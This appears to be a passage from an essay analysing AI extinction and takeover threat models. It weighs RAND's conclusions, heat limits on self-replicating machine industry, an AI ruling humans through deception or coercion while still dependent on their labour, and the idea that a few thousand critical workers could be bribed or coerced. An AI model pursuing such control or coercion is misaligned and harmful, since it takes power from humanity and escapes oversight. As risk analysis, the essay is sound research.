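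RAND also says that extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. That may be right for the three it studied, but a self-sufficient industry could kill people just by growing. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. In the simple climate model that Freitas used for grey goo, releasing about 9,700 terawatts of extra heat, roughly nine doublings of current use, would warm the planet by 4°C. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 28°C. Solar power would add less heat, but panels covering all the land on Earth would produce only about 5,000 terawatts, and nobody could farm underneath them. If machine industry doubled every year, it would reach either limit about a decade after matching people's current energy use. For this to kill people, they would have to be unable to stop the growth throughout that decade.

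### What copying alone would supply

Copying software does not by itself meet any of RAND's four requirements. Having many copies would help with deceiving people and breaking into chemical plants, but it would also give people more chances to notice.

Replication alone does not give machines a goal of human extinction. Selection would favour copies that spread, and as long as the machines depended on people, killing everyone would end their spread. This gives some protection if the population is merely evolving, but none if somebody has instructed the machines to kill.

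Making more copies of themselves helps machines least with surviving without people. Even copies spread across many countries would all stop if the world's power grids failed and nobody repaired them. The hundreds of millions of human-level AI workers that Karnofsky imagined on Cold Takes could design robots and plan factories, but people would have to do the physical work until the robots were built.

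### Losing control without dying out

An AI that still needed people might keep them alive and rule them. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND tested the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everyone to gain control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

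The reply is right that losing control is a lower threshold than extinction, and that a superintelligence doesn't have to limit itself to RAND's three methods. The Dutch example is less helpful, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and soldiers to occupy it afterwards. An AI without robots would have to rely on people to enforce its orders, and they could refuse. It would need to keep enough of them loyal, frightened or deceived.

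Cotra also thinks AI could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. In his debate with her, Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a society of workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its orders exactly. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hoped people would not put up with it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, treats a lasting loss of power as the default outcome of advanced AI.

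If machines took control and people could never regain it, this would be an existential catastrophe even if billions survived. The machines would not have to be self-sufficient, but if they still depended on human workers, people would have some bargaining power, because the workers who run the power stations could stop. That bargaining power would shrink as robots took over their jobs.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map which jobs in mines, power stations and chip factories still need a person, and to track how the number of people needed changes. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to bribe or coerce all of them.
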